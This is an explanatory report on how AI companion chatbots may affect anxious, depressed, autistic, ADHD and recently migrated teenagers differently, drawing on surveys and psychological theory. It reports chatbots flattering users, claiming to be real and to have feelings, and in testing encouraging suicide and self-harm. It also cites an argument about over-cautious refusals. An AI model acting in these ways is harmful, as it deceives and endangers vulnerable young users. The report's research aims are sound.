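# How AI companions may affect teenagers differently: anxiety, depression, neurodivergence and recent migration

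## AI companions, the groups of teenagers, and what "differential harm" means

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, role-play, comfort or personal talk. Character.AI and Replika, the best-known products built for this purpose, let users chat with an invented character that has its own name and personality. Many people also talk about their lives with general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions and help with writing and schoolwork. Both kinds spread quickly among teenagers after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and parents, clinicians and lawmakers soon began to ask whether they do harm. Much of that debate treats teenagers as a single population, but the harms and benefits may differ for teenagers who have anxiety or depression, are autistic, have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or have recently moved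 to a new country.

### What counts as an AI companion

A chatbot's intended purpose is a poor guide to how teenagers use it. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR for *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he has ChatGPT and Gemini write practice questions and explain concepts from class. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. He was using a study aid as a companion for a few minutes.

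Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's media use, also defined AI companions by how people use them. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Robb and Mann told the teenagers they surveyed that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters". They named Character.AI and Replika, added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if a person used them as companions, and excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The definition is sensible, but respondents had to decide for themselves when chatting with ChatGPT counted as companionship.

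The definition of AI companions used here includes general-purpose chatbots, because counting only purpose-built products would miss much of what teenagers use. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization, asked teenagers about six named chatbots. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, reported that 59% use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.ai. The definition excludes chatbots that clinicians design as treatments. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, stress that these tools usually run under tight controls and clinical oversight that consumer products lack, so good results from a therapy chatbot are weak evidence about the effects of ChatGPT.

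### How many teenagers use them

Estimates of use among American teenagers range from about one in eight to nearly three in four. The highest comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages that autumn, and 64% said they ever use a chatbot of any kind.

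Those two results seem inconsistent, because everyone who uses a companion uses a chatbot, so the Pew figure should be larger. Part of the gap may come from wording, since a teenager who tried Replika once might truthfully say she does not "use" chatbots. More of it probably comes from respondents who counted ordinary chatbot use as companion use. In the Common Sense Media survey, 46% said they see AI companions as a tool or program, and only 33% reported using them for social interaction and relationships, a category that included conversation practice, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance.

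The two organizations' figures are much closer when the questions ask about a specific purpose. Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers use companions for emotional or mental health support. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same Pew survey, reported that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

Broader question wording again raises the reported figure, and so does counting only children who use AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, since 14% use no AI. Only 13% of AI users have such conversations every week, and 5% of all the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot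 before anyone else.

The highest recent figure for personal use comes from the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity that surveyed 5,500 students. According to NPR, nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The charity's own release, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), reports that more than half use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. However, using a chatbot while stressed is a loose criterion for companionship. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that she has a chatbot help her prioritize tasks when they overwhelm her. She might well answer yes to such a survey question, though few people would call her use companionship.

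The newest general survey counts chatbots and companions together, so its figures are best read as an upper limit on companion use. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which presents Common Sense Media's October 2026 census of 1,211 young people, reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% use it at least weekly. Nearly three-quarters have used these chatbots by age 13, the minimum age on most of the popular ones. Together, the surveys suggest that roughly one American teenager in eight had used a chatbot for emotional support in 2025, and perhaps a third had used one for something social or personal. Both shares may well be higher now.

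### The groups and their overlap

Anxiety disorders involve persistent fear or worry that is out of proportion to its cause and gets in the way of school, sleep or friendships. One of them, social anxiety disorder, centers on fear of other people's judgment, so a conversation partner that cannot gossip has an obvious appeal. Depression means at least two weeks of low or irritable mood, or of lost interest in almost everything, along with changes in sleep, appetite, energy or concentration and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Surveys mostly measure both with symptom questionnaires, so "teenagers with depression" often means teenagers with high scores, whether or not a clinician has seen them.

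Autism is a lifelong developmental condition marked by differences in social communication, a strong need for routine or intense interests, and often unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. ADHD begins in childhood and involves persistent inattention, impulsivity or restlessness. Many people with ADHD also struggle to start tasks and calm strong feelings. Researchers often group the two conditions as "neurodivergent". Some let participants identify themselves as such, while others require a diagnosis.

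Recent migration is a circumstance rather than a condition. Recently migrated young people have moved to a new country within the last few years, some as refugees and some without their parents. Many are learning a language while looking for friends, and some have an uncertain legal status. Ethnicity is a poor stand-in for recent migration because many people from ethnic minorities were born in the country where they live. McClain and colleagues report results by race and ethnicity but not by migration. Their sample covers teenagers who live with a parent and could answer in English or Spanish, so it would almost certainly exclude a boy who arrived alone from Afghanistan last year.

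The groups overlap heavily. Van Steensel, Bögels and Perrin (2011), in *Anxiety Disorders in Children and Adolescents with Autistic Spectrum Disorders*, pooled 31 studies of autistic people under 18 and found that about 40% had at least one anxiety disorder. Lai, Kassee and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of Co-occurring Mental Health Diagnoses in the Autism Population*, found a lower rate of anxiety disorders across all ages, about 20%, and rates of about 11% for depressive disorders and 28% for ADHD. The underlying studies recruited and assessed people in different ways, so a range is safer than a single number, and the depression figure is not specific to teenagers. Even if the lower estimates are right, researchers who compare how companions affect autistic and non-autistic teenagers are also comparing a more anxious group with a less anxious one, and may attribute an effect of anxiety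 to autism.

### The harms and benefits at issue

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot to manage feelings, and becoming distressed or having difficulty when it is unavailable. Nagata and colleagues cite interview studies in which adolescents and young adults describe attachment, withdrawal-like distress and failed attempts to cut down. Surveys measure reliance more crudely. Common Sense Media counted 29% of young AI users as showing at least one sign of dependency, but one of its three questions was about homework. On the question closest to emotional reliance, 11% agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do.

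Displacement occurs when teenagers spend time with a chatbot, or confide in one, instead of people. There is little sign of lost time with people in the general teenage population. Robb and Mann found that 80% of companion users spend more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spend less. However, a third of users had at least once chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. An hour a week with a chatbot is no threat to a friendship, but it may matter a good deal if the teenager mentions self-harm only to the chatbot.

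Bad advice can be dangerous or merely too agreeable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* reports that Common Sense Media's testers easily got companion products to encourage suicide and self-harm, and that the products often claimed to be real and to have feelings. The milder problem is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a personal conflict.

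A missed crisis happens at a particular moment, when a teenager reveals suicidal thoughts or abuse and the chatbot neither recognizes the danger nor directs them to help. Ordinary surveys barely capture this. Common Sense Media found that 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI had received information from a chatbot about mental health support, but most of the others may never have needed it.

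Privacy loss takes longer to become apparent. About a quarter of companion users in the 2025 survey had shared personal or private information, and Robb and Mann note that Character.AI's terms at the time gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use what people typed. The potential harm is greater when the information is more sensitive, such as a diagnosis or a family's immigration status.

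Teenagers also report benefits. Among companion users, 18% say they go to companions for advice, 17% value their constant availability and 14% value their lack of judgment. Of these users, 39% say they have used a social skill in real life after practicing it with a companion, most often starting a conversation, though nobody checked whether those conversations went well. Practice that leads to a friendship is a real benefit, and so is a late-night exchange that ends with a counselor's phone number. The same features can also do harm, since a chatbot that never judges is easy to confide in, and teenagers may come to prefer it to people.

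### Three sources of differential harm

Differential harm is harm that is more frequent or more severe in one group than in another, whatever the cause. The cause matters because it determines what would help. A group may suffer more harm because more of its members use companions. It may also have a higher baseline risk, meaning that the bad outcome is more common among its members even without companions. Finally, the same use may have effects that differ in size or direction between groups, which is called effect modification.

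An invented example shows how these can differ. In this example, each of three groups has 1,000 teenagers, and companion use raises the risk of a bad outcome, such as a depressive episode within the year. The number of extra cases in each group is the number of users multiplied by the rise in risk.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users per 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
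| Risk without use | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Risk with use | 7% | 7% | 28% |
| Rise in risk (percentage points) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Risk ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Extra cases per 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Group B has three times as many extra cases as group A only because three times as many of its members use companions. The risk to each user is the same in both groups. Group C has four times as many extra cases as group A, with no more users, because its members started with a higher risk. A 40% increase on their 20% risk adds 8 cases per 100 users.

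Whether group C also shows effect modification depends on the scale. The risk ratio, which is the risk with use divided by the risk without it, is 1.4 in all three groups, so companions affect them equally on that scale. But the rise in percentage points is four times as large in C as in A. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that companions "affect vulnerable teenagers more strongly" means little unless the scale is stated. Percentage points usually matter more to a parent or regulator because they translate into numbers of teenagers. A difference in the risk ratio would point to a cause other than heavier use or a higher baseline risk. For example, a group D with the same usage and baseline as A, but whose risk doubled with use from 5% to 10%, would have 5 extra cases. The gap with A would have to come from something about those teenagers or how the chatbot responds to them.

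Total cases can also mislead. Group A ends the year with 52 depressive episodes and group C with 208, but companions account for only 6 of the 156 additional episodes in group C. Someone who knew only that group C fares far worse and that some of its members use companions could wrongly blame the chatbots for the whole gap. It would also be wrong to dismiss the chatbots' effect because group C was struggling anyway. If a company made its product safer for everyone, so that the ratio fell from 1.4 to 1.2, it would prevent 1 case in group A, 3 in B and 4 in C, and it would not need to know which group each user belonged to.

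The example assumes that use causes the rise, which researchers have to establish. Nagata and colleagues caution that most studies of adolescents and chatbots measure use and symptoms at a single point in time. Teenagers who already feel worse may be the ones who seek out a companion, so in such a study a risk of 28% among group C's users could reflect the chatbot, their state when they first opened it, or both. Showing that the effect differs between two groups is harder still, and takes far larger samples than showing that an effect exists.

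## Theories of why the effects might differ

Most of the theories that researchers apply to AI companions come from earlier work by psychologists and media scholars on online gaming, television and the treatment of anxious patients. Some explain only why one group of teenagers would use companions more than another, while others explain why the same use would help or harm one group more.

### Compensatory use

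The usual explanation for heavy use is compensatory use, in which people turn to a technology to meet a social or emotional need unmet elsewhere. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther set out the idea in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013), arguing that research on "internet addiction" paid too little attention to people's reasons for going online. If two lonely people play the same game for the same number of hours, one for company and the other because he likes winning, only the first is compensating. Kardefelt-Winther followed this up with a survey of World of Warcraft players in *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors* (2014). He suggested that some traits may seem to predict excessive play only because researchers examine them in isolation.

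The theory predicts that distressed teenagers will use chatbots more for company but not more for homework, and that they will use them less once they find company elsewhere. It would count against the theory if lonely teenagers used chatbots more for everything, or if they became lonely only after they began using them heavily.

A survey of 1,379 Chinese college students fits the prediction about motives. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, found that depression was correlated with using chatbots for companionship (0.17) but not for learning (0.02). Loneliness statistically accounted for about half of the link with companionship use, but when men and women were analyzed separately, it helped explain the link only for men, which the theory does not explain. Depression scores also explained only about 3%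 of the variation in companionship use. The students were 22 on average, and they answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether depression or companionship use came first. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports a link between adolescents' anxiety and their dependence on AI, but it did not measure loneliness or motives and so does not test the compensatory explanation.

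Compensation explains why a group might use companions more, but not whether that use is harmful. A lonely teenager who feels better after an hour with a chatbot has compensated successfully.

### Displacement

An hour with a chatbot could still do some harm if it replaced a conversation with a person. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors, two of them high school students, call this "relational displacement". ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* gives one of their examples, a teenager who seeks a chatbot's approval after arguing with a partner. The teenager feels better but gets no practice at settling the argument. Ha and her co-authors also worry about "maladaptive relational learning", in which a teenager used to instant, consistent validation comes to expect it from friends and partners.

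If chatbots displace human contact, a teenager who spends more time with one should later spend less time with people, or confide in them less. Finding that the chatbot replaced television, or that friendships held steady as use rose, would count against the theory. It is unclear from the theory which groups would suffer most. A teenager with two friends loses more from a neglected friendship than one with ten, but a teenager with no friends has little contact to displace. Ha and her colleagues accept that chatbots may help teenagers who are disabled, live in rural areas or have little access to counseling.

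Similar fears about the early internet turned out to be exaggerated. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, note that the research group that first warned of people replacing social contact with the internet later found that the effects had largely disappeared. Social media can strengthen friendships, because teenagers use it to confide in their friends. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot, unlike social media, does not connect people to each other. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and judged the evidence on whether chatbots replace human contact in the long term to be limited.

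### Anthropomorphism

A chatbot can more easily stand in for a friend if the teenager sees it as someone. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three causes that lead people to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. First, people know the most about humans, so they rely on that knowledge until they understand the thing better. Second, they want to understand and predict its behavior. Third, they want social contact, so people who lack it should be more likely to see a machine as having a mind.

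The theory therefore predicts that lonely teenagers will attribute more feeling to a chatbot than socially connected teenagers who read the same messages. It also predicts that teenagers who learn how a language model produces text will attribute less feeling to it. A study that found no difference in either case would be evidence against the theory.

Lai and colleagues' survey offers only weak support for this theory. Lonelier students saw slightly more of a mind in chatbots, but the correlation was just 0.10. Loneliness also predicted companionship use more strongly among students who saw little mind in chatbots, so some lonely people may use them for company without believing they have minds.

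It is also difficult to measure whether teenagers believe a chatbot has a mind. Li and colleagues note that users may respond to a chatbot as if it had one even when they know it is artificial, so a teenager who says "it's just a program" may still feel guilty about ignoring it. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* applies the theory to children's use of voice assistants, but a child has many more reasons to see a companion as a person when it has a name, a backstory and a memory of past conversations.

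### Differential susceptibility to media effects

Valkenburg and Peter (2013) addressed unequal media effects in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*. In thousands of earlier studies, researchers had found mostly small effects. For violent video games and aggression, pooled correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. A small average may mean that games hardly affect anyone, but the average would be the same if games had no effect on four players in five and five times the average effect on the rest.

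The model has four parts:

- Media effects depend on a person's dispositions (including personality, beliefs and mood), stage of development and social surroundings.
- The effects come about through what happens during use, which may be mental effort, emotion or physical arousal.
- The characteristics that lead people to use a medium also change how strongly they respond to it.
- The effects feed back into later use, later responses and the characteristics themselves.

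The third part is the most important for comparing groups, because it links heavier use with effect modification. A simple equation separates the two:

outcome = a + b × use + c × trait + d × (use × trait)

Effect modification here is the difference, in points on a depression scale, between how an extra hour of companion use changes the scores of teenagers with an anxiety disorder and how it changes the scores of those without one. The model predicts that anxious teenagers will use companions more and that this difference will not be zero. A large study that found heavier use but a difference close to zero would support only the first prediction. Valkenburg and Peter themselves called the evidence that dispositions predict media use strong and the evidence that dispositions change its effects weaker. They found little evidence that stage of development changes the effects.

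In one model of media effects, the link between use and effect is partly explained by people's tendency to choose media that match what they already think and feel. Matching content is easier to process, seems familiar and calls up more related thoughts, so it should also affect them more. The model dates from an era of television, advertising, games and social media, and it fits AI companions less well because a chatbot, unlike a film, adapts its replies to what the user has just written. Two groups of teenagers may therefore be affected differently because they respond differently to the same replies, or because they receive different replies.

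The model's flexibility is also its main weakness. It allows a trait to strengthen or weaken an effect, and a supporter can always attribute a disappointing average effect to a group that nobody measured. A study can count against the model only if researchers predict in advance which group will differ and in which direction.

### Sycophancy, and one reply with two readers

Chatbots tend to match their users' views because of how companies train them. In one common method, people rate alternative answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Zaboski and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others that found this tendency, called sycophancy, in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task, which suggests that the cause is the training method rather than a fault in one product. A chatbot can avoid sycophancy and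 still be warm, for example by acknowledging that a teenager is frightened without agreeing that she is in danger.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot on a Monday morning that she feels sick and cannot face school. It replies that her feelings make complete sense, that she knows her own limits best, and that it will be there all day if she wants to talk.

An AI companion's reply could harm a teenager who is afraid of giving a presentation on Monday if it leads her to stay home. Her stomach ache is gone by nine, so she learns that staying home works without finding out how the presentation would have gone. When the teacher moves it to Wednesday, she feels worse than she did on Monday.

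The same words could help a girl who has been threatened by two classmates for a month. She has told nobody and has begun to think she is overreacting. The reply makes her feel taken seriously, so she types out what has been happening and reads it to her father that evening. Staying home also keeps her out of real danger for a day.

The chatbot could have learned which girl it was talking to by asking what she expected to happen at school. *School refusal behavior in children and adolescents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several motives for staying out of school: relief from bad feelings, escape from other people's judgment, attention from important people, and rewards outside school. A chatbot that offers company all day could become one of those rewards.

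Staying home may matter only when it becomes a habit. *Preliminary Findings on School Refusal Outcomes in Children and Adolescents* covers 92 psychiatric outpatients under 15 who were already refusing school at their first visit. Within a year, 37% had returned to school, and the odds of returning were about three times as high for those who had been refusing for less than a year. Children with milder problems may also have shorter absences, so a long absence did not necessarily keep the others from returning.

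### Anxiety

Anxiety persists partly because avoidance relieves it in the short run. A boy who dreads the cafeteria eats in the library, and the relief makes him more likely to do the same tomorrow. He never finds out that most people in the cafeteria would have ignored him. Reassurance can work the same way. He asks his mother whether his classmates hate him, she says of course not, and he feels better until the doubt returns and he asks again.

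Exposure therapy breaks this cycle by having people face what they fear without the usual escape. Zaboski and colleagues, who write about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), explain that the patient predicts a disaster, tolerates the uncertainty and sees that the disaster does not happen. This forms a memory of safety that competes with the fear but does not erase it. An answer that removes the uncertainty too early may weaken that lesson.

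People who give reassurance eventually get tired, hedge or refuse. A chatbot replies at once, often sounds certain, addresses the exact worry and can answer the same question 20 times. Zaboski and colleagues argue that this removes the discomfort and delay that recovery requires. Sycophancy makes the problem worse if the chatbot also treats the fear as reasonable. The researchers predict that the urge to ask again returns faster after a chatbot's reassurance than after comparable reassurance from a person, so an equal or longer gap would count against their theory. They also expect the harm to depend on how fast, certain and closely matched to the worry the reply is, whether a person or a chatbot gives it. A slower and more tentative chatbot should therefore do less harm.

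Some people with OCD describe something close to this. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analyzed 100 posts about AI from an online OCD forum, including many from people who wanted to stop asking chatbots for reassurance. One writer now asked ChatGPT for reassurance instead of friends, and suspected that the friends therefore thought the OCD had improved. If this is common, chatbot use could hide a worsening problem from the people most likely to notice it. But another writer said that AI reassurance always ended the spiral, and a third reported that ChatGPT had refused to give any more. Barkhuff excluded posts whose writers said they were under 18, and OCD is a separate diagnosis from the anxiety disorders, so applying the theory to anxious teenagers extends it to a different age group and a different condition.

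An anxious teenager could also use a chatbot to practice socializing. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), earlier research suggests that companions can help people rehearse difficult social situations. This resembles the gentle first steps of exposure therapy, but it works as exposure only if something might go wrong. A character that is always kind gives a shy teenager little chance to learn that they can cope with an awkward silence.

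*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots designed for therapy and found no significant improvement in anxiety. Only one of the studies it reviewed used exposure, so the result provides little evidence about whether practicing feared situations with a chatbot could help.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest distinguishing practice from reassurance by asking how the person knows when to stop. A teenager who rehearses a phone call twice and then dials has finished a task, but one who keeps asking questions until she feels calm is seeking reassurance, even if the questions are about the call. A teenager using a chatbot alone has no stopping point set in advance, whereas a therapist can provide one. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy*, a case report on a woman with panic disorder and a fear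 of vomiting, the patient used ChatGPT for seven-minute general-knowledge tasks during exposures, under agreed limits meant to keep it from becoming another form of avoidance.

Refusing to answer may also cause problems. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice from chatbots, accepts that people with anxiety should avoid seeking reassurance from them. But it notes that many do not know they have a disorder or cannot get therapy, and argues that standard safety messages leave these people still distressed. In theory, a reply that names the worry, answers once and suggests a next step would avoid both problems.

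### Depression

A depressed teenager often tells a chatbot what he has already concluded instead of asking a question. Suppose a boy writes that his friends only invite him out of pity. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that he deserves friends who really value him. This sounds kind, but it treats his guess about their motives as a fact. It also fits his mood, so according to Valkenburg and Peter's model, it should seem especially true to him. The chatbot didn't cause the original thought, but it helps him act on it. He cancels his plans for Saturday and loses the chance to see that his friends are glad when he turns up. With less company and less to enjoy, his mood gets worse, and he has more reason to believe what he wrote.

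Treatment research supports the part of this account about withdrawal. In behavioral activation, depressed people plan worthwhile activities and do them without waiting until they feel like it. The meta-analysis of therapy chatbots cites evidence that behavioral activation may work about as well as a full course of cognitive behavioral therapy. If so, a chatbot that helps the boy keep his plans should do more for him than one that only sympathizes. The account would be wrong if depressed teenagers who received agreeable replies were no more hopeless or withdrawn afterward than similar teenagers whose chatbots gently questioned them.

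Nagata and colleagues describe a related argument based on the interpersonal theory of suicide, which traces the wish to die to the beliefs that one does not belong and that one is a burden. AI companions might make teenagers feel they belong less by taking the place of people, and feel more of a burden by making them less likely to seek help. The theory concerns suicide in general, and applying it to chatbots is still a proposal.

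A chatbot could also help teenagers who believe they are a burden. A girl who stays silent to avoid worrying her parents may confide in a chatbot because she cannot worry it, and typing the words once may make them easier to say aloud. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which analyzes Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, describes companions as an "always available emotional entry point" for disclosure. Companions would be serving that purpose if depressed teenagers who confide in a chatbot tell a person sooner than similar teenagers who do not. But the relief of typing could also remove the pressure to tell anyone, and confiding in the chatbot would then replace the more important step of telling a person.

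### Autism

A chatbot may appeal to an autistic teenager partly because she does not have to manage eye contact or follow several people talking at once, and nobody gets impatient when she keeps asking about the same subject. Meduri, Marraffa and colleagues (2026), in *From chat to change*, reviewed conversational technologies for autistic people and found that the tools tend to offer predictable interaction, low social pressure and repeated practice. They argue that such tools could support planning and daily routines, but report that skills learned with them rarely transfer to everyday life, because most of the tools are used only in controlled settings.

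Their review mostly covers tools built for education or therapy, and a commercial companion is less predictable. It may answer the same question differently at different times, and an update can change its personality. Meduri and colleagues warn that even sudden changes of pace or wording can make an autistic user feel less secure. A teenager who chose a companion for its consistency could therefore be hurt more than others when the company changes it.

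Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because each side has trouble imagining the other's experience. He called this the "double empathy problem". He was challenging the assumption, common in arguments for social practice, that the autistic person is the one who needs to improve. Meduri and colleagues, by contrast, cite research that attributes rigidity, unusual timing and difficulty repairing misunderstandings to autistic speakers.

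If Milton is right, a chatbot that coaches an autistic girl to sound like her classmates may mainly teach her to hide her traits, while her classmates learn nothing about her. The chatbot may also misread her, since it was trained on text written mostly by non-autistic people. Milton's argument also suggests that the harm from displacement depends on whose company the chatbot replaces. She may lose little by spending an evening with a chatbot instead of classmates who mock her, but a great deal if she gives up an evening with an autistic friend who shares her interests.

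The proposed dangers for autistic teenagers are that they will take a companion's claims literally and become intensely attached to it. Some autistic people take statements at face value, so they may be more likely to believe a companion that claims to be real or to have feelings. A girl who reads that a character missed her while she was at school may feel obliged to come back. An intense interest in that character could also leave less time for other things. Both ideas are extrapolations from traits that vary widely among autistic people. The anthropomorphism theory predicts effects in both directions, since loneliness should make an autistic teenager more likely to see the chatbot as a person, while a keen interest in how the software works should make her less likely to. This case for a special risk would fail if autistic teenagers proved no more likely than others to believe a character's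 claims, or no more upset by losing it.

### ADHD

Many people with ADHD find it hard to keep working toward a distant reward, and a chatbot provides an immediate one. A boy might open it to ask about a history essay, mention an argument with a friend, get a sympathetic answer within seconds and still be typing at midnight. Nagata and colleagues suggest that adolescents with ADHD symptoms may be especially drawn to conversations that provide constant attention and validation without social consequences. The harm could come from the difficulty of stopping, even if every reply is sensible. Lost sleep would be an early sign, and it would make concentrating harder the next day. An appetite for novelty might instead lead him to get bored and delete the app within a week. Evidence that teenagers with ADHD stop as easily as others would count against this theory.

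The other proposed mechanism is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Nagata and colleagues cite interviews in which people with ADHD describe using generative AI to start tasks, organize, plan and manage their emotions. A chatbot that divides a history essay into six small steps may help a teenager with ADHD start it. But if the chatbot does all the planning, the teenager may get less practice at planning.

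Relying on a chatbot to plan harms a teenager with ADHD only if he would otherwise have learned to plan without it. A planning aid that he uses for life may be a reasonable accommodation, like glasses. Zaboski and colleagues expect support to fade as the skill develops, but they also warn therapists against taking away AI help that lets a patient start tasks or write emails. A fair test would compare how well teenagers with ADHD plan without the chatbot before and after months of use, and would also count the work they finished with it. Much of this is ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot, but it becomes companion use when the teenager also relies on the chatbot to calm him down before he can begin a task.

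### Recent migration

The account for recently migrated young people is the most speculative, because it combines general ideas about migration with theories of media use. It begins with acculturative stress, the strain of adapting to a new culture while trying to keep ties to the old one. For example, a girl who moved eight months ago might follow a chemistry lesson in her new language but not the jokes at lunch. She is tired of asking people to repeat themselves, and her closest friends live in another time zone. A chatbot answers in her first language at any hour and never seems impatient.

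The theory of compensatory use predicts that a girl who has recently migrated will turn to an AI companion more than classmates who have settled in, and less as she makes friends. Displacement could make those friends harder to make. If she spends lunch on her phone during the months when other students are forming groups, she may find it harder to join them later. But at first she has few local friendships to displace, so companions might do her less harm than they would do a girl with an established circle of friends.

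A teenager who has recently migrated could use a chatbot to prepare for spending time with classmates. She can practice small talk in the new language without embarrassment, ask what a slang word means, or find out whether a classmate's "we should hang out" was a real invitation. She can also ask about dating or religion without her parents or teachers knowing. The practice is useful if she then talks to people. If her conversations with classmates increased along with her chatbot use, the theory that chatbots displace human contact would be wrong in her case.

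The advice a teenager gets from a chatbot may favor one culture over another. In an interview study that Barkhuff describes, some people who had used chatbots for mental health support wanted them to be more culturally aware. *Balancing Urgency and Care*, a study of school refusal at a French center for adolescents, notes that in some families living between cultures, going to school can feel like a break with the family's roots. If the frightened 14-year-old came from such a family, telling her that she knows her own limits best could encourage her to follow her own wishes when she was actually torn between her parents and her school.

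Valkenburg and Peter's model only loosely predicts how a chatbot would affect a girl whose family and school give her different answers. They expect media messages to have more effect when the people around the user agree with the message, and less when those people disagree. But they also note that adolescents often question their parents' authority over friendships and other personal matters. Because the girl's family and school differ, almost any advice from a chatbot will match what one of them tells her. The advice could help her explain herself to her parents or give her a reason to stop trying.

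## Surveys: which teenagers turn to chatbots and what they report

Large surveys in England and North America support the main prediction of compensatory use, that distressed and lonely teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort more than their classmates do. But estimates of how many teenagers do this vary widely, and few surveys record whether teenagers are autistic, have ADHD or have recently migrated.

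### The OxWell survey in England

The most detailed comparison of users with non-users comes from the OxWell Student Survey, which University of Oxford researchers run in English secondary schools and colleges. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, who took the survey between February and May 2025. Students marked the sources of mental health support they had used in the past year on a list that ranged from websites to specialist services. Only 662 students (2.7%) marked AI platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

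The researchers then tested ten characteristics together, so each result is adjusted for the other nine. The table gives adjusted odds ratios for some of the characteristics that were clearly linked to use. The second column compares only chatbot users. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

| | Odds of using a chatbot for support | Odds that a user wanted more support |
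|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety symptoms (per standard deviation) | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) | 1.30 (1.05–1.64) |
| Ever self-harmed | 1.39 (1.09–1.78) | 2.12 (1.28–3.57) |
| Often lonely | 1.58 (1.20–2.10) | 2.06 (1.13–3.77) |
| Often short of food | 1.87 (1.18–2.85) | 3.25 (1.06–12.28) |
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 (2.64–4.04) | 1.80 (1.09–2.99) |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and roughly one student in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average. Suppose a student with average symptoms has a 2% chance of using a chatbot for support. With an odds ratio of 1.46, the chance would be about 2.9% for a similar student whose symptoms are one standard deviation higher, and about 4.2% if they are two standard deviations higher. Distress therefore makes a real difference, but most very distressed students still did not report using a chatbot this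 way.

Ethnicity was more strongly linked to chatbot use than symptoms were. Asian students had about three times the odds of use of White students with similar symptoms, loneliness and family circumstances, and every other ethnic minority group also had higher odds. Asian users were the only group significantly more likely to call the chatbot helpful. The pattern also appears outside England. A survey of US college students covered by Neuroscience News found about twice the odds of use among Asian students. Neither survey explains the pattern, and ethnicity does not reliably indicate who has recently migrated.

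Of the users who rated the chatbot's support, 55.9% called it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. Ratings did not differ significantly between students with more symptoms and other students, which is mild evidence against the idea that anxious or depressed teenagers find chatbots especially comforting or useless. But the analysis included only 541 users, too few to rule out a moderate difference. A teenager may also find a reply helpful even though it makes her problem worse. An anxious boy who asks whether his classmates hate him, for example, would probably call the reassurance helpful each time.

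Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that students use chatbots to supplement other support, because 92.1% of users had also used another source. But that figure counts websites and other online tools. Only 83.5% had also used support from people, including friends, family, school staff and health services. The other 16.5% relied on online sources alone, including 52 students who used only a chatbot. Chatbots could also replace other support for some problems among students who use both, since a student might tell a friend about exam stress and only the chatbot about self-harm.

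Among users, 63.2% wanted more support than they had received. This could mean that chatbots leave teenagers' needs unmet, or that students with the greatest needs try everything available, including chatbots. To tell which, researchers would need to compare these users with equally distressed students who sought help only from people.

### Why 2.7% and 19.2% can both be sound

RAND, a US research organization, reached a figure seven times as high. Its November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, weighted to match the US population, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*).

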